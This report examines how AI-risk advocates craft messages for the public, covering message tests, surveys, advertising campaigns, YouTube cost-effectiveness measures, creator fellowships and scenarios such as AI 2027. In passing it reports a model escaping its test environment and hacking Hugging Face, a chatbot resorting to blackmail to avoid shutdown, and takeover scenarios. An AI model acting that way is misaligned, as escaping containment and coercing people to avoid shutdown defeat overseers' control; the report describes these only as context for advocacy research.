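| 35 to 44 | More attentive to mental health |
| 25 to 34 | Strongest response to inequality |
| 18 to 24 | Existential risk fourth of the six themes |
| Women | Stronger response to children than men |
| People without children | Children ranked second |
| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | Main audience for weapons of mass destruction |

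According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, however, it ranked last or second to last for most groups, and the youngest adults ranked it above two other themes.

### What the ranking leaves open

Each message was shown more than 3,500 times, so chance should have little effect on individual scores. A bigger weakness is that only three messages represent each theme. Much of the low score for mental health came from one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Three better messages about extinction might have raised that theme's score too. Seismic also varied the tactic, such as stating a risk, telling a story or appealing to what most people think. It found that theme mattered more than tactic, but with 18 messages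 spread over six themes, very few messages tested each combination of theme and tactic.

A choice between messages doesn't measure persuasion either. Someone may pick the message about jobs because they already believe it, and hearing it again won't change their mind. A message about extinction could lose most of these comparisons and still change more minds, because it is new to more people. Picking a message also didn't commit anyone to signing or writing anything.

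Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. If that is common, jobs could be the winning theme in a message test and still produce few letters to Congress.

The test is also more than a year old, so it predates the resignations and public warnings of 2026, and an autumn election in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. None of the six themes tested covered data centers or the environment.

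### The people most likely to act

Seismic chose its audiences using an earlier, larger survey. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. 60% worried about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while only 31% felt confident that AI would benefit humanity. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But when respondents ranked problems in general, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, later found Swedes more pessimistic than people in those five countries, especially about unemployment and disinformation.

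The Seismic Foundation showed respondents 15 pairs of opposing statements and asked where they stood between the two statements in each pair. It combined answers that tended to go together, then used a clustering algorithm to divide respondents into 20 groups with similar views. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents the five groups that Seismic considers closest to civic action and concentrates on two of them.

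Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20.2 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI eagerly and go to protests much more often than average. Many have mid-level office jobs, and the group is twice as likely as other respondents to say AI could soon do almost all of their work. World Guardians, about 31.2 million people, are somewhat older and richer, lean socially progressive, vote reliably and sign petitions. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

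Seismic's description of the World Guardians complicates its advice. They care about large, impersonal problems and see AI's existential risks as adding to the world's other threats, so a message about extinction might suit them better than it suits the average American in the October test. That test was a separate survey in one country, so it can't show which messages would move either group. Seismic also picked the five groups partly for their concern about AI and their habit of taking action, so those traits are not findings. Campaigners do get a description of where people in these groups work, what news they follow and what else they care about.

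### Experiments that measure change

A better test gives different people different texts and then records what they believe or do. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of this kind in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing people were to act after reading about various harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives these scores:

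| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The lab probably set the top score at 100 and scaled the others relative to it, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that the extinction text persuaded a seventh as many people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much better evidence than a stated intention. But the essay gives only the overall share, so it isn't clear whether readers of the extinction text signed less often than other participants.

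Extinction came last in both this trial and Seismic's test, though they used different methods in different countries. Jobs came first in one and well behind the environment in the other. That fits what Seismic's focus groups said about jobs and politics. A planning committee can refuse a specific data center, whereas someone who fears losing their job to AI has no obvious official to write to. In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Anger may make people act, or people already inclined to act may just get angry more quickly.

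In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to divide its British participants into eight groups. If it did so, each group had about 430 people. The lab also warned that messages that work in a survey may not mobilise anyone outside it.

Campaigners who talk about jobs and inequality risk making AI a partisan issue, because parties already have familiar, opposing positions on both. In another experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) concluded that people are harder to mobilise when AI becomes partisan. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation and counted real signatures on Change.org petitions.

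*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing a warning of catastrophe, though it was designed to test whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". The final sample was 815 Americans, recruited through the survey site Prolific between January and May 2026 and surveyed before and after reading three articles. Human-sounding language made little or no difference to how they saw AI.

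To check that reading could change views in one sitting, the researchers gave another text, the "Doomsday" packet, to 100 of the recruits and kept the 97 who passed a reading test. Its articles covered catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. The researchers reported the results as Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more probable the answers were if views had changed than if they hadn't. Readers became more negative about AI's overall effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (about 37). Their views on AI replacing human workers barely changed. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI.

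So a frightening text can change minds, which counts against the idea that people block such messages out. But it may not change the beliefs a campaign needs to change. Readers became gloomier about AI in general without clearly becoming more worried about losing control of it. They also lost faith in testing, which would help a group that wants a ban on superintelligence but could hurt one that wants a law requiring safety tests. The researchers compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of a group that had read something neutral. They also paid each participant $16.50 and excluded those who failed a reading test. If people protect themselves from thoughts of death by looking away, as a television viewer can by changing the channel, the study would have missed it, because it excluded anyone who didn't read the text closely enough to pass.

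In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reported that 79% of 100 Americans felt more concerned about catastrophic risk after spending about three minutes reading one of four short texts. A story about humans gradually losing control had the largest average effect, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance. The evidence is weak because Wilson asked people directly whether the text had changed their minds, which may have encouraged them to say yes, and because 20 of the 100 were his friends and family.

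Critics of the 2023 statements said that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments summarised by Neuroscience News, researchers at the University of Zurich showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. People still took present harms more seriously, and the university summed up the result as "we fear for our jobs more than for our survival". A campaign can therefore mention both kinds of risk without reducing concern about either, at least in the short run.

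### An incident that made the danger plausible

The most recent test combined the two themes. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to react to a script as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends an order that worked with all four groups, starting with current problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centers, followed by a recent incident, then possible catastrophes, and finally specific laws.

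The first version of the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, full details emerged about how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Future dangers they had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed possible.

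This supports part of Seismic's argument, because people engaged with catastrophe once they had a real example, as they had with nuclear war after Hiroshima. It doesn't support leaving catastrophe out of the message. The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Seismic had feared that such films would make the risk look silly, but Engagious thinks they gave people a familiar reference point.

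Engagious published no scores, and it changed more than one thing between rounds, so some of the improvement it credits to the incident may have come from other changes. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did better. The firm also tested an optimistic script opposing regulation and found its arguments weak, though a well-funded opponent might write a better one.

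One serious objection in the groups came from some conservative men, who worried that American rules would not bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so for them the concern was an argument for a treaty as well as against acting alone.

Not every researcher recommends starting with harm. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable damage and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. It is meant to build understanding of AI's social effects, including bias, rather than to recruit activists, which may explain much of the difference. Even so, people who believe that unemployment or extinction is inevitable have little reason to write to a legislator.

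### Protect What's Human

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used everyday themes in paid advertising. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign to build support for state and federal AI regulation. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and FLI said it could spend up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

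Two of its 60-second advertisements closely match Seismic's two best themes. One asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says machines can't raise children. The other, "Hands", is about work. Its narrator says "our hands built America" and the same hands must build what comes next, and it ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI". "Hands" appeals to pride more than to fear of unemployment, which fits Seismic's finding that people worry about respect and being replaceable as well as about wages.

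The best-known person to endorse the campaign is Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother. She sued Google and Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot he had used, and later settled. She had also testified before Congress. Unlike the AI executives whose warnings left conservatives unmoved, Garcia has no product to sell and describes something that has already happened. Combs quotes FLI describing its position as "pro-human" and not opposed to technology.

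FLI budgeted $1.2 million, or about 11 cents per resident, for television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina to push state lawmakers to act, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). The whole $8 million campaign is about 6% of the $125 million held by a political committee aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. FLI can't match that spending, so its advertisements would have to persuade far more people per dollar or lead to unpaid activity.

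The campaign's website is blunter than its advertisements. Its call-to-action page says big technology companies are racing to build "uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans", then invites visitors to sign up for alerts. Someone who visits because of an advertisement about children therefore soon reads the argument about control. The Future of Life Institute calls the campaign the start of a "pro-human movement", and it later brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for a one-day assembly.

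FLI does not appear to have published any measure of what the advertisements changed. Because the campaign started in five states, FLI could have tested its effect by polling those states and similar ones before and after the advertisements ran, or by choosing at random which cities saw them first.

### Whether it wins the wrong laws

Laws about jobs and children may do nothing about superintelligence. After lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors. Either step might satisfy a parent who joined a campaign because of chatbots, but neither would affect how a company trains its most powerful model. A campaign about jobs could likewise end in grants for retraining workers.

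*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that public anger about a narrow harm can produce broad rules. To prevent chatbots from encouraging suicide, for example, a legislature might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The paper compares this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. It calls the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and accepts that campaigns may win only age limits or parental controls, or lead companies to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

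The LessWrong essay gives a more detailed precedent, Britain's Online Safety Act. A coroner found that harmful online material had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, and her father's campaign helped lead to the act. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces it against internet platforms. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots, and Parliament debated and rejected a petition to repeal it. This shows that a law passed in response to one kind of harm can survive and be extended, but the extensions have covered other harmful content, not the training of dangerous AI systems.

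The essay also mentions that California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from frontier models in the same 2025 session, but it gives no evidence that the first helped the second pass. It calls the overlap between everyday safeguards and frontier regulation its least proven claim.

Some people object that advertising about children misleads the public if a group's leaders mainly fear extinction. Viewers may feel tricked when they find out, and opponents will tell them. MIRI has complained for years about advocates who say something weaker in public than they believe. The objection is weaker against FLI, which had openly called for a prohibition on superintelligence four months before the advertisements appeared. An organisation can also sincerely care about both children and extinction. The risk is greater for a group that never mentions its main concern.

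Appealing to people's other complaints about AI may not bring in many recruits. One organiser says PauseAI once got a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, and nobody responded. He had expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction later, but few joined. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but people who are angry about AI art may want a campaign on that specific issue.

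How much the choice of message matters depends on the policy a group wants. In its first round, Engagious found that people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents, an emergency off-switch and tighter controls on chip exports. A group that wants those laws may be able to win support without mentioning extinction. A ban on superintelligence was not among the six, and voters who had heard only about jobs and children would probably have little reason to ask for one.

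## Online video and its cost per minute watched

FLI bought airtime for its advertisements. Other groups pay people who already have an audience, and ControlAI has gained far more views this way than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to an April 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

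Until recently, the donors behind AI safety mostly ignored the public. Over a decade, they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which placed sympathetic people in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti told the newspaper there was still a "massive awareness gap with the public". FLI now runs a digital media accelerator, which had funded 30 projects by April. Its application form mentions spending $100,000 a month. A year at that rate would cost about as much as FLI's advertising budget for North Carolina.

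ControlAI's figures compare reach only. They don't include what the collaborations cost, how long people watched, or whether anyone did anything afterwards.

### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a way to compare channels by what a donor gets for each dollar. Their model was GiveWell, which does this for global health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

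quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

The first three factors give the total time people spent watching. Some creators sent their own figures. For the rest, Abramovitch collected views and lengths from YouTube and assumed the average viewer watched 33% of each video. The other three factors are judgements, and anyone can copy the spreadsheet and substitute their own.

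| Factor | What it measures | Reference point | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience quality | How much the average viewer could affect the world | 1 = a person picked at random from the whole world | 0.1 to 100 |
| Fidelity | How well the video conveys its message, and how important that message is | 1 = the average of Robert Miles's AI safety videos | 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the scorer most wants to spread | 1 = exactly that message, −1 = its opposite | −1 to 1 |

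A video's fidelity is measured against the videos of Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. If you would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of his, the other video's fidelity is 1/4. A video's alignment, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems, is how much you value its message relative to the message you most want viewers to hear. If you most want viewers to change careers, and value a call to pause AI half as much, a video calling for a pause has an alignment of 0.5.

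The final score is the number of quality-adjusted minutes divided by cost. Cost includes the market value of unpaid work, since videos by a creator living on savings would otherwise appear cheap until the savings ran out. Abramovitch then subtracts any income from advertisements and sponsors from the cost.

Miles's own channel makes a convenient example. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million minutes watched, after allowing for the 33%, and a cost of $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Fidelity is 1 by definition, and he also scored the message at 1:

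31,600,000 × 12 × 1 × 1 = 379,200,000 quality-adjusted minutes

379,200,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = about 379 per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good AI safety channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they considered a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, which cost about $8 million and reached 120 million people:

120,000,000 × 0.5 ÷ $8,000,000 = 7.5 minutes per dollar

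They rounded this to 8, then multiplied by 3 because American viewers have more influence than the average person, which gave 24. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video also buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. The figures for these alternatives exclude the cost of making the video.

The channels' lead over the Super Bowl depends partly on that audience quality weight of 3. In the comments, Abramovitch suggested using income as a rough guide to audience quality, which would give the average American a weight of about 7. The advertisement would then score a little over 50, and a good channel would score about three to six times as high, rather than six to twelve.

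Abramovitch and Chen also had a stake in the answer. In the newsletter version of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen wrote that videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund, his funding platform, and that it might start a fellowship for creators. Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, soon advertised such a fellowship using a similar figure. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* called 120 viewer minutes per dollar "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" and proposed to pay 20 people for three months. Abramovitch and Chen's stake doesn't make their numbers wrong, and they published their method, invited corrections and received many.

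### Disputed data, disputed weights

Miles supplied some of the corrections. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes watched on his channel, and he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Abramovitch had also left out the many videos Miles appeared in on Computerphile, a computer science channel. Miles estimated that the ones made since he began receiving grants added another 74.8 million minutes.

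| Data used for Miles | Minutes watched | Cost | Score with a weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 379 |
| YouTube's records, same cost | 46.4 million | $1 million | 557 |
| YouTube's records, grants only | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 1,856 |
| Computerphile added, grants only | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 4,849 |

The last row is probably too generous. It leaves out the years Miles worked unpaid, which the $1 million was meant to cover, and whatever Computerphile spent. But one commenter pointed out that not all of his grants went to videos. Depending on which costs are counted, the most famous channel in the field could score anywhere from about 400 to almost 5,000, and that range assumes the 12 is right.

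Michaël Trazzi, who interviews researchers on his channel The Inside View and posts clips on TikTok, found a similar error. Abramovitch had asked him for minutes watched but received only views, so Abramovitch estimated the minutes and listed the TikTok clips at 18 minutes per dollar. Trazzi later added up 4.15 million minutes. Even using Abramovitch's figure of $26,000 for the cost, that is about 160 minutes per dollar.

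The two men also disagreed about how much a minute of viewing was worth. Abramovitch's weights for the clips multiply to 0.1, which would lower the corrected figure from 160 to 16. Trazzi's multiply to about 1, which leaves it at 160. Trazzi had an obvious interest in a higher score, and he halved his own figure for fidelity after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in. But he also had a good objection to Abramovitch's weights, which made a minute of The Inside View worth a sixtieth of a minute of Miles's videos, even though the second most watched video on The Inside View is an interview with Miles.

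Miles's high audience weight came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone named Miles first. He met roughly 46 of them at Mox and a weekly social event, and messaged the other four, who work in AI safety. Three people told him they had entered the field because of Miles, which is good evidence that Miles recruits researchers. Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. A campaign for legislation might prefer the developer, who is more likely to vote and may already know his congressman. The audience weights depend on a theory of change, so a group that uses the published weights also adopts the theory behind them.

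Subtracting income from cost causes another problem. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, had cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so Abramovitch counted its cost as $250,000, which tripled its score. If it had broken even, its cost would have been zero and its score infinite. A podcast that supports itself is a good thing, but it doesn't need a donor, and the measure is meant to help donors decide where to give.

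Abramovitch and Chen also looked only at existing channels. A funder who backs new creators will pay for some who fail, and the average cost per minute watched should include that spending.

### The hundredth minute

The measure counts the hundredth minute someone watches the same as the first. One commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post said he would rather have 100 million people see a two-minute introduction than 4 million see an hour-long one. By this measure, the hour-long video does better, with 240 million minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch replied that he might agree with the commenter in that case, but would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. His reply implies that he values a minute of the long video at somewhere between two-thirds and five-sixths of a minute of the short one. He thought this was close enough to equal for a first attempt.

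Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that the first minute matters far more than the hundredth, and ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips then came first with 217 views per dollar, while Miles got 7. Dickens also suggested using the logarithm of the minutes each person watches, but creators can't see how long each viewer stayed.

Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, defended long videos with evidence from advertising. He wrote that companies pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, because short clips rarely persuade anyone to buy anything. His own earnings suggest that extra minutes are worth less, since a 40-minute video earned him $7 per thousand views and a 10-minute one earned $4, less than twice the money for four times the length. He attributed the difference to YouTube showing more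 advertisements in the longer video. Advertisers at least check whether people buy, but persuading someone to buy a product isn't the same as persuading them that AI is dangerous.

*YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reported that YouTube was changing how it counts views, so figures from before and after the change may not be comparable. Creators who need views also have a reason to make their message more dramatic. Spartz told an audience of creators that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, did poorly at first. He then found a detail in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. The fidelity factor could lower the score of a video with a misleading title, but a scorer would have to read the paper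 to know whether the title was misleading.

### Two thousand emails

Trazzi's best objection was that attention isn't action. In May 2025 a small animation channel called Siliconversations released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The trick was to use ControlAI's online tool to email a representative, and the creator spent the whole video urging people to do it. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails:

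2,000 ÷ 80,000 = 2.5%

ControlAI had also worked with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, on a video that reached 1.4 million views. After talking to people at both organisations, Trazzi believed that this video had produced far fewer emails. He gave no figure, but if it produced fewer than 2,000, the rate was below 0.15% of views, and the Siliconversations video produced at least 17 times as many emails per view. A ranking by minutes watched would almost certainly have put the Rational Animations video far ahead. Trazzi wanted to rank by the share of viewers who act instead, and he would have put Siliconversations at the top. Abramovitch's list didn't include that channel.

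This is a good argument for asking viewers to do one specific thing and devoting the video to it, rather than leaving a link in the description. It is less useful for predicting what a bigger budget would achieve. People who follow a small channel about AI risk are probably more willing to send an email than 1.4 million strangers, and a second video would reach many people who had already sent one. Some viewers may also have sent more than one email, in which case fewer than 2.5% took part.

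Emails are also only an intermediate goal. At the rate of ControlAI's British email campaign, 2,000 emails would produce only one or two parliamentary signatures. Trazzi accepted that some videos have a slower effect, by prompting career changes that take years. Counting emails would not capture this effect.

One commenter compared viewer minutes to the number of bednets a charity hands out, when the outcome that matters is cases of malaria. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, has tried to measure something closer to an outcome. It surveys people after they read or watch its material, and says that on average 22% change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and are still persuaded later. Its founder also calculated 254 minutes of attention per dollar, without adjusting for quality. He warned that this figure may be too high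 because it relies mostly on circulation, and many people who buy a newspaper never reach a given article. Even so, newspapers may not be as far behind YouTube as advocates moving to video assume.

### What a staffed channel costs

80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit, runs its own channel, AI in Context. It released two long videos in 2025. One dramatised AI 2027, a scenario about AI getting out of control, and the other told how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came to call itself MechaHitler. By December, 80,000 Hours had these results:

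| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. That video got more than 500 unadjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, and the second got about 150. A donor who judged the channel in the summer of 2025 by its only real release would have expected more than three times as many minutes per dollar as the second video delivered. Members of the team had warned about this, and the second video is still a great success by ordinary standards. 80,000 Hours has since reported that the first video has passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

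The low cost also depends on the audience 80,000 Hours already had. It announced the first video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, and the $160,000 doesn't include the years of work spent building that list. The value of staff time is also uncertain. Abramovitch had put the cost of the same video at $126,000, using figures from the channel's presenter, Aric Floyd.

80,000 Hours says it knows little about the videos' effect. It guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because readers pay closer attention and are more likely to be the people it wants to reach. At the bottom of that range, the two videos cost about $33 and $117 for the equivalent of one hour's reading, which it still considers cheap compared with its other programmes. But it had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently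 afterwards. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure how, and without a specific ask, the channel's results are almost impossible to judge by Trazzi's standard.

The money does buy control over the videos. The team writes the script over several weeks, pays for a film crew, consults technical advisers and may go through more than 200 comments in a single round of editing. Each video took 9 to 11 weeks to make. Rational Animations works on a larger scale. It told Abramovitch that it had received $4.4 million in grants, more than all the other channels on his list had spent combined. It had the most views on the list but came eighth in minutes per dollar.

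### Fellowships and sponsored creators

A group that can't afford its own studio can pay independent creators, but it then loses some control over what they say.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides what the videos say |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed channel (AI in Context, Rational Animations) | A nonprofit or its donors | Staff |
| Sponsored video (ControlAI and SciShow) | The advocacy group | The creator, under a paid agreement |
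| Frame Fellowship | Donors | Fellows, with 60% of their output on AI's effects on society |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | MIRI and others | Fellows, on almost any subject |
| Team Human | Nobody pays creators to sign | Creators, who all endorse one fixed statement |

Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for an episode about AI, but told the Washington Post that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His doubts may make him more credible to viewers who share them, but he won't present ControlAI's conclusion as his own. Green also admired the MechaHitler video and, without being paid, told his followers to watch it twice. 80,000 Hours saw no noticeable rise in views, though many new subscribers said they had come because of him.

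Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which trains people who already make videos. Its first group met in San Francisco from January to March 2026. Frame chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants and gave them money, studio space and advice from creators such as Miles. It counted more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks, or about 27,000 views per piece. Together, these pieces drew fewer views than the AI 2027 video, but that video was the most successful of its kind, and Frame was also trying to build careers. Frame's report doesn't give the programme's cost, so outsiders can't calculate minutes or views per dollar.

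Frame's better argument is about the people its fellows reach. One fellow, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya, has lived mostly in London, and makes TikTok videos about AI and work. About 70% of her followers are women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora. Few of them would otherwise come across AI safety, so the minutes they spend watching her videos would count for a lot under a measure that gave extra weight to reaching people new to the subject.

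After the programme, 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI, Seismic and similar groups. Frame counts this as a success, but it also means the movement now pays many of the independent voices it trained. Frame has scheduled a second round for August to November 2026.

### A video a day about anything

The bootcamp Plz Don't Kill Us gave up nearly all control of the message. In July 2026, almost 60 fellows lived rent-free at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley, and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. According to Transformer, the videos could be about anything as long as they weren't carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. The organisers, Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven and a writer known as Aella, tried hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to mention AI.

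The bootcamp's organisers hoped that creators who kept their own subjects and personalities would build loyal audiences, and that some would come to care about AI risk and talk about it sincerely. One organiser, who works for MIRI, also wanted to know popular creators whom the movement could call on later, and said he hoped for more views per dollar than advertising would buy. The bootcamp's most viewed video, a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend, succeeds by that standard. Its score in Abramovitch's formula would be about zero, because its alignment would be about zero. Neither measure covers what the organisers wanted most, which was future help from creators who might become famous.

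Most fellows never had a hit. Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers and usually posts about hair and fashion, came close to the organisers' ideal with a video about the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Another fellow, Avisha NessAiver, got more than 6 million views for a TikTok correcting exaggerated claims about how much water data centers use. The correction is a public service, but it undercuts a complaint that other campaigners rely on. The organisers had not yet done a full review when Transformer published its article.

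The fellows were free to say anything, but their videos varied little on whether to take extinction risk seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of them and never saw one that argued against doing so, though Fernandez said he would have encouraged it. He also worried that fellows would want to agree with people they thought were cool. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows and has advised MIRI on communications, recommended giving up control of the narrative. CJ doubted that the project could reach anyone who didn't already agree with its founders, because it offered no moral argument of the kind that moves the left or the right.

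Critics called the bootcamp astroturfing, a paid imitation of a grassroots movement. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm had just run an eight-week creator programme, wrote of "unaccountable dark money". One fellow said the description technically fit. The charge matters because the groups are paying for trust. Sponsored episodes are labelled, so viewers can discount them. It is much less clear what someone should disclose if they spend a free month in Berkeley and later post about AI because they have become worried about it. It is probably safest to mention the free month in the video, since an opponent who finds out later will present the silence as proof of a plot.

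### Team Human's 300 million subscriptions

Team Human, launched on 3 October 2026, asks popular creators to sign a statement and encourages them to make videos. Its founders are Spartz, Mario Joos and Oliver Gilpin, and the Center for AI Safety supports it. The 24-word statement says that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, reported that creators received nothing for signing. The Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos on the subject, which the campaign says creators must label.

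Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI pointed out that this total counts subscriptions rather than people, so someone who follows five of the channels is counted five times. Following a channel also doesn't mean agreeing with its owner about AI. The engineer and entertainer Mark Rober accounts for 83.1 million of the subscriptions, and the five largest channels account for more than half. Several of the biggest channels make games and family entertainment, so many of their viewers are probably too young to vote.

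A creator's signature doesn't guarantee a video either. The Center for AI Safety's announcement named three creators who had published one: Lindsay Nikole, Kyle Hill and Spartz. Hill has 2.8 million subscribers, and Spartz's own channel had just over 300,000 in April.

The creators signed for different reasons. Nikole mentioned the environment, Jenny Hoyos mentioned misinformation, and the maker of Joseph's Machines mentioned the Hugging Face hack. A short statement like FLI's can accommodate all of these concerns. But the page around the statement goes further and endorses FLI's call for a prohibition, and someone who signed to support a slowdown may not want a prohibition.

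Team Human has a clear ask, which AI in Context lacked: it wants viewers to sign a petition. It collects postcodes so that it can send representatives the signatures of their own constituents, though a name on a list will carry less weight than a personal letter. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. Neither its 8 October announcement nor the petition's page in the first days of the campaign gave a total. The petition would have more signatures than FLI's superintelligence statement if it gained one for roughly every 2,200 subscriptions.

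## Scenarios and films: AI 2027 and The AI Doc

The first long video from 80,000 Hours, which has passed 10 million views, retold a story that others had already published as a website. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario, meaning a detailed account of one possible future. It describes month by month how AI might develop until it either wipes out humanity or leaves a few people with enormous power.

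Arguments about AI risk usually move from general premises to a general conclusion, such as that an AI with the wrong goals would try to take control. Someone can accept every step and still have no idea who would build this AI, when, or why nobody would stop it. A scenario has to include those details, which makes the danger easier to picture but also easier to dispute, because a sceptic can point to the month when the story stops being believable.

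Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. He thought a scenario would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument, and that more people would read it to the end.

### A forecast with a plot

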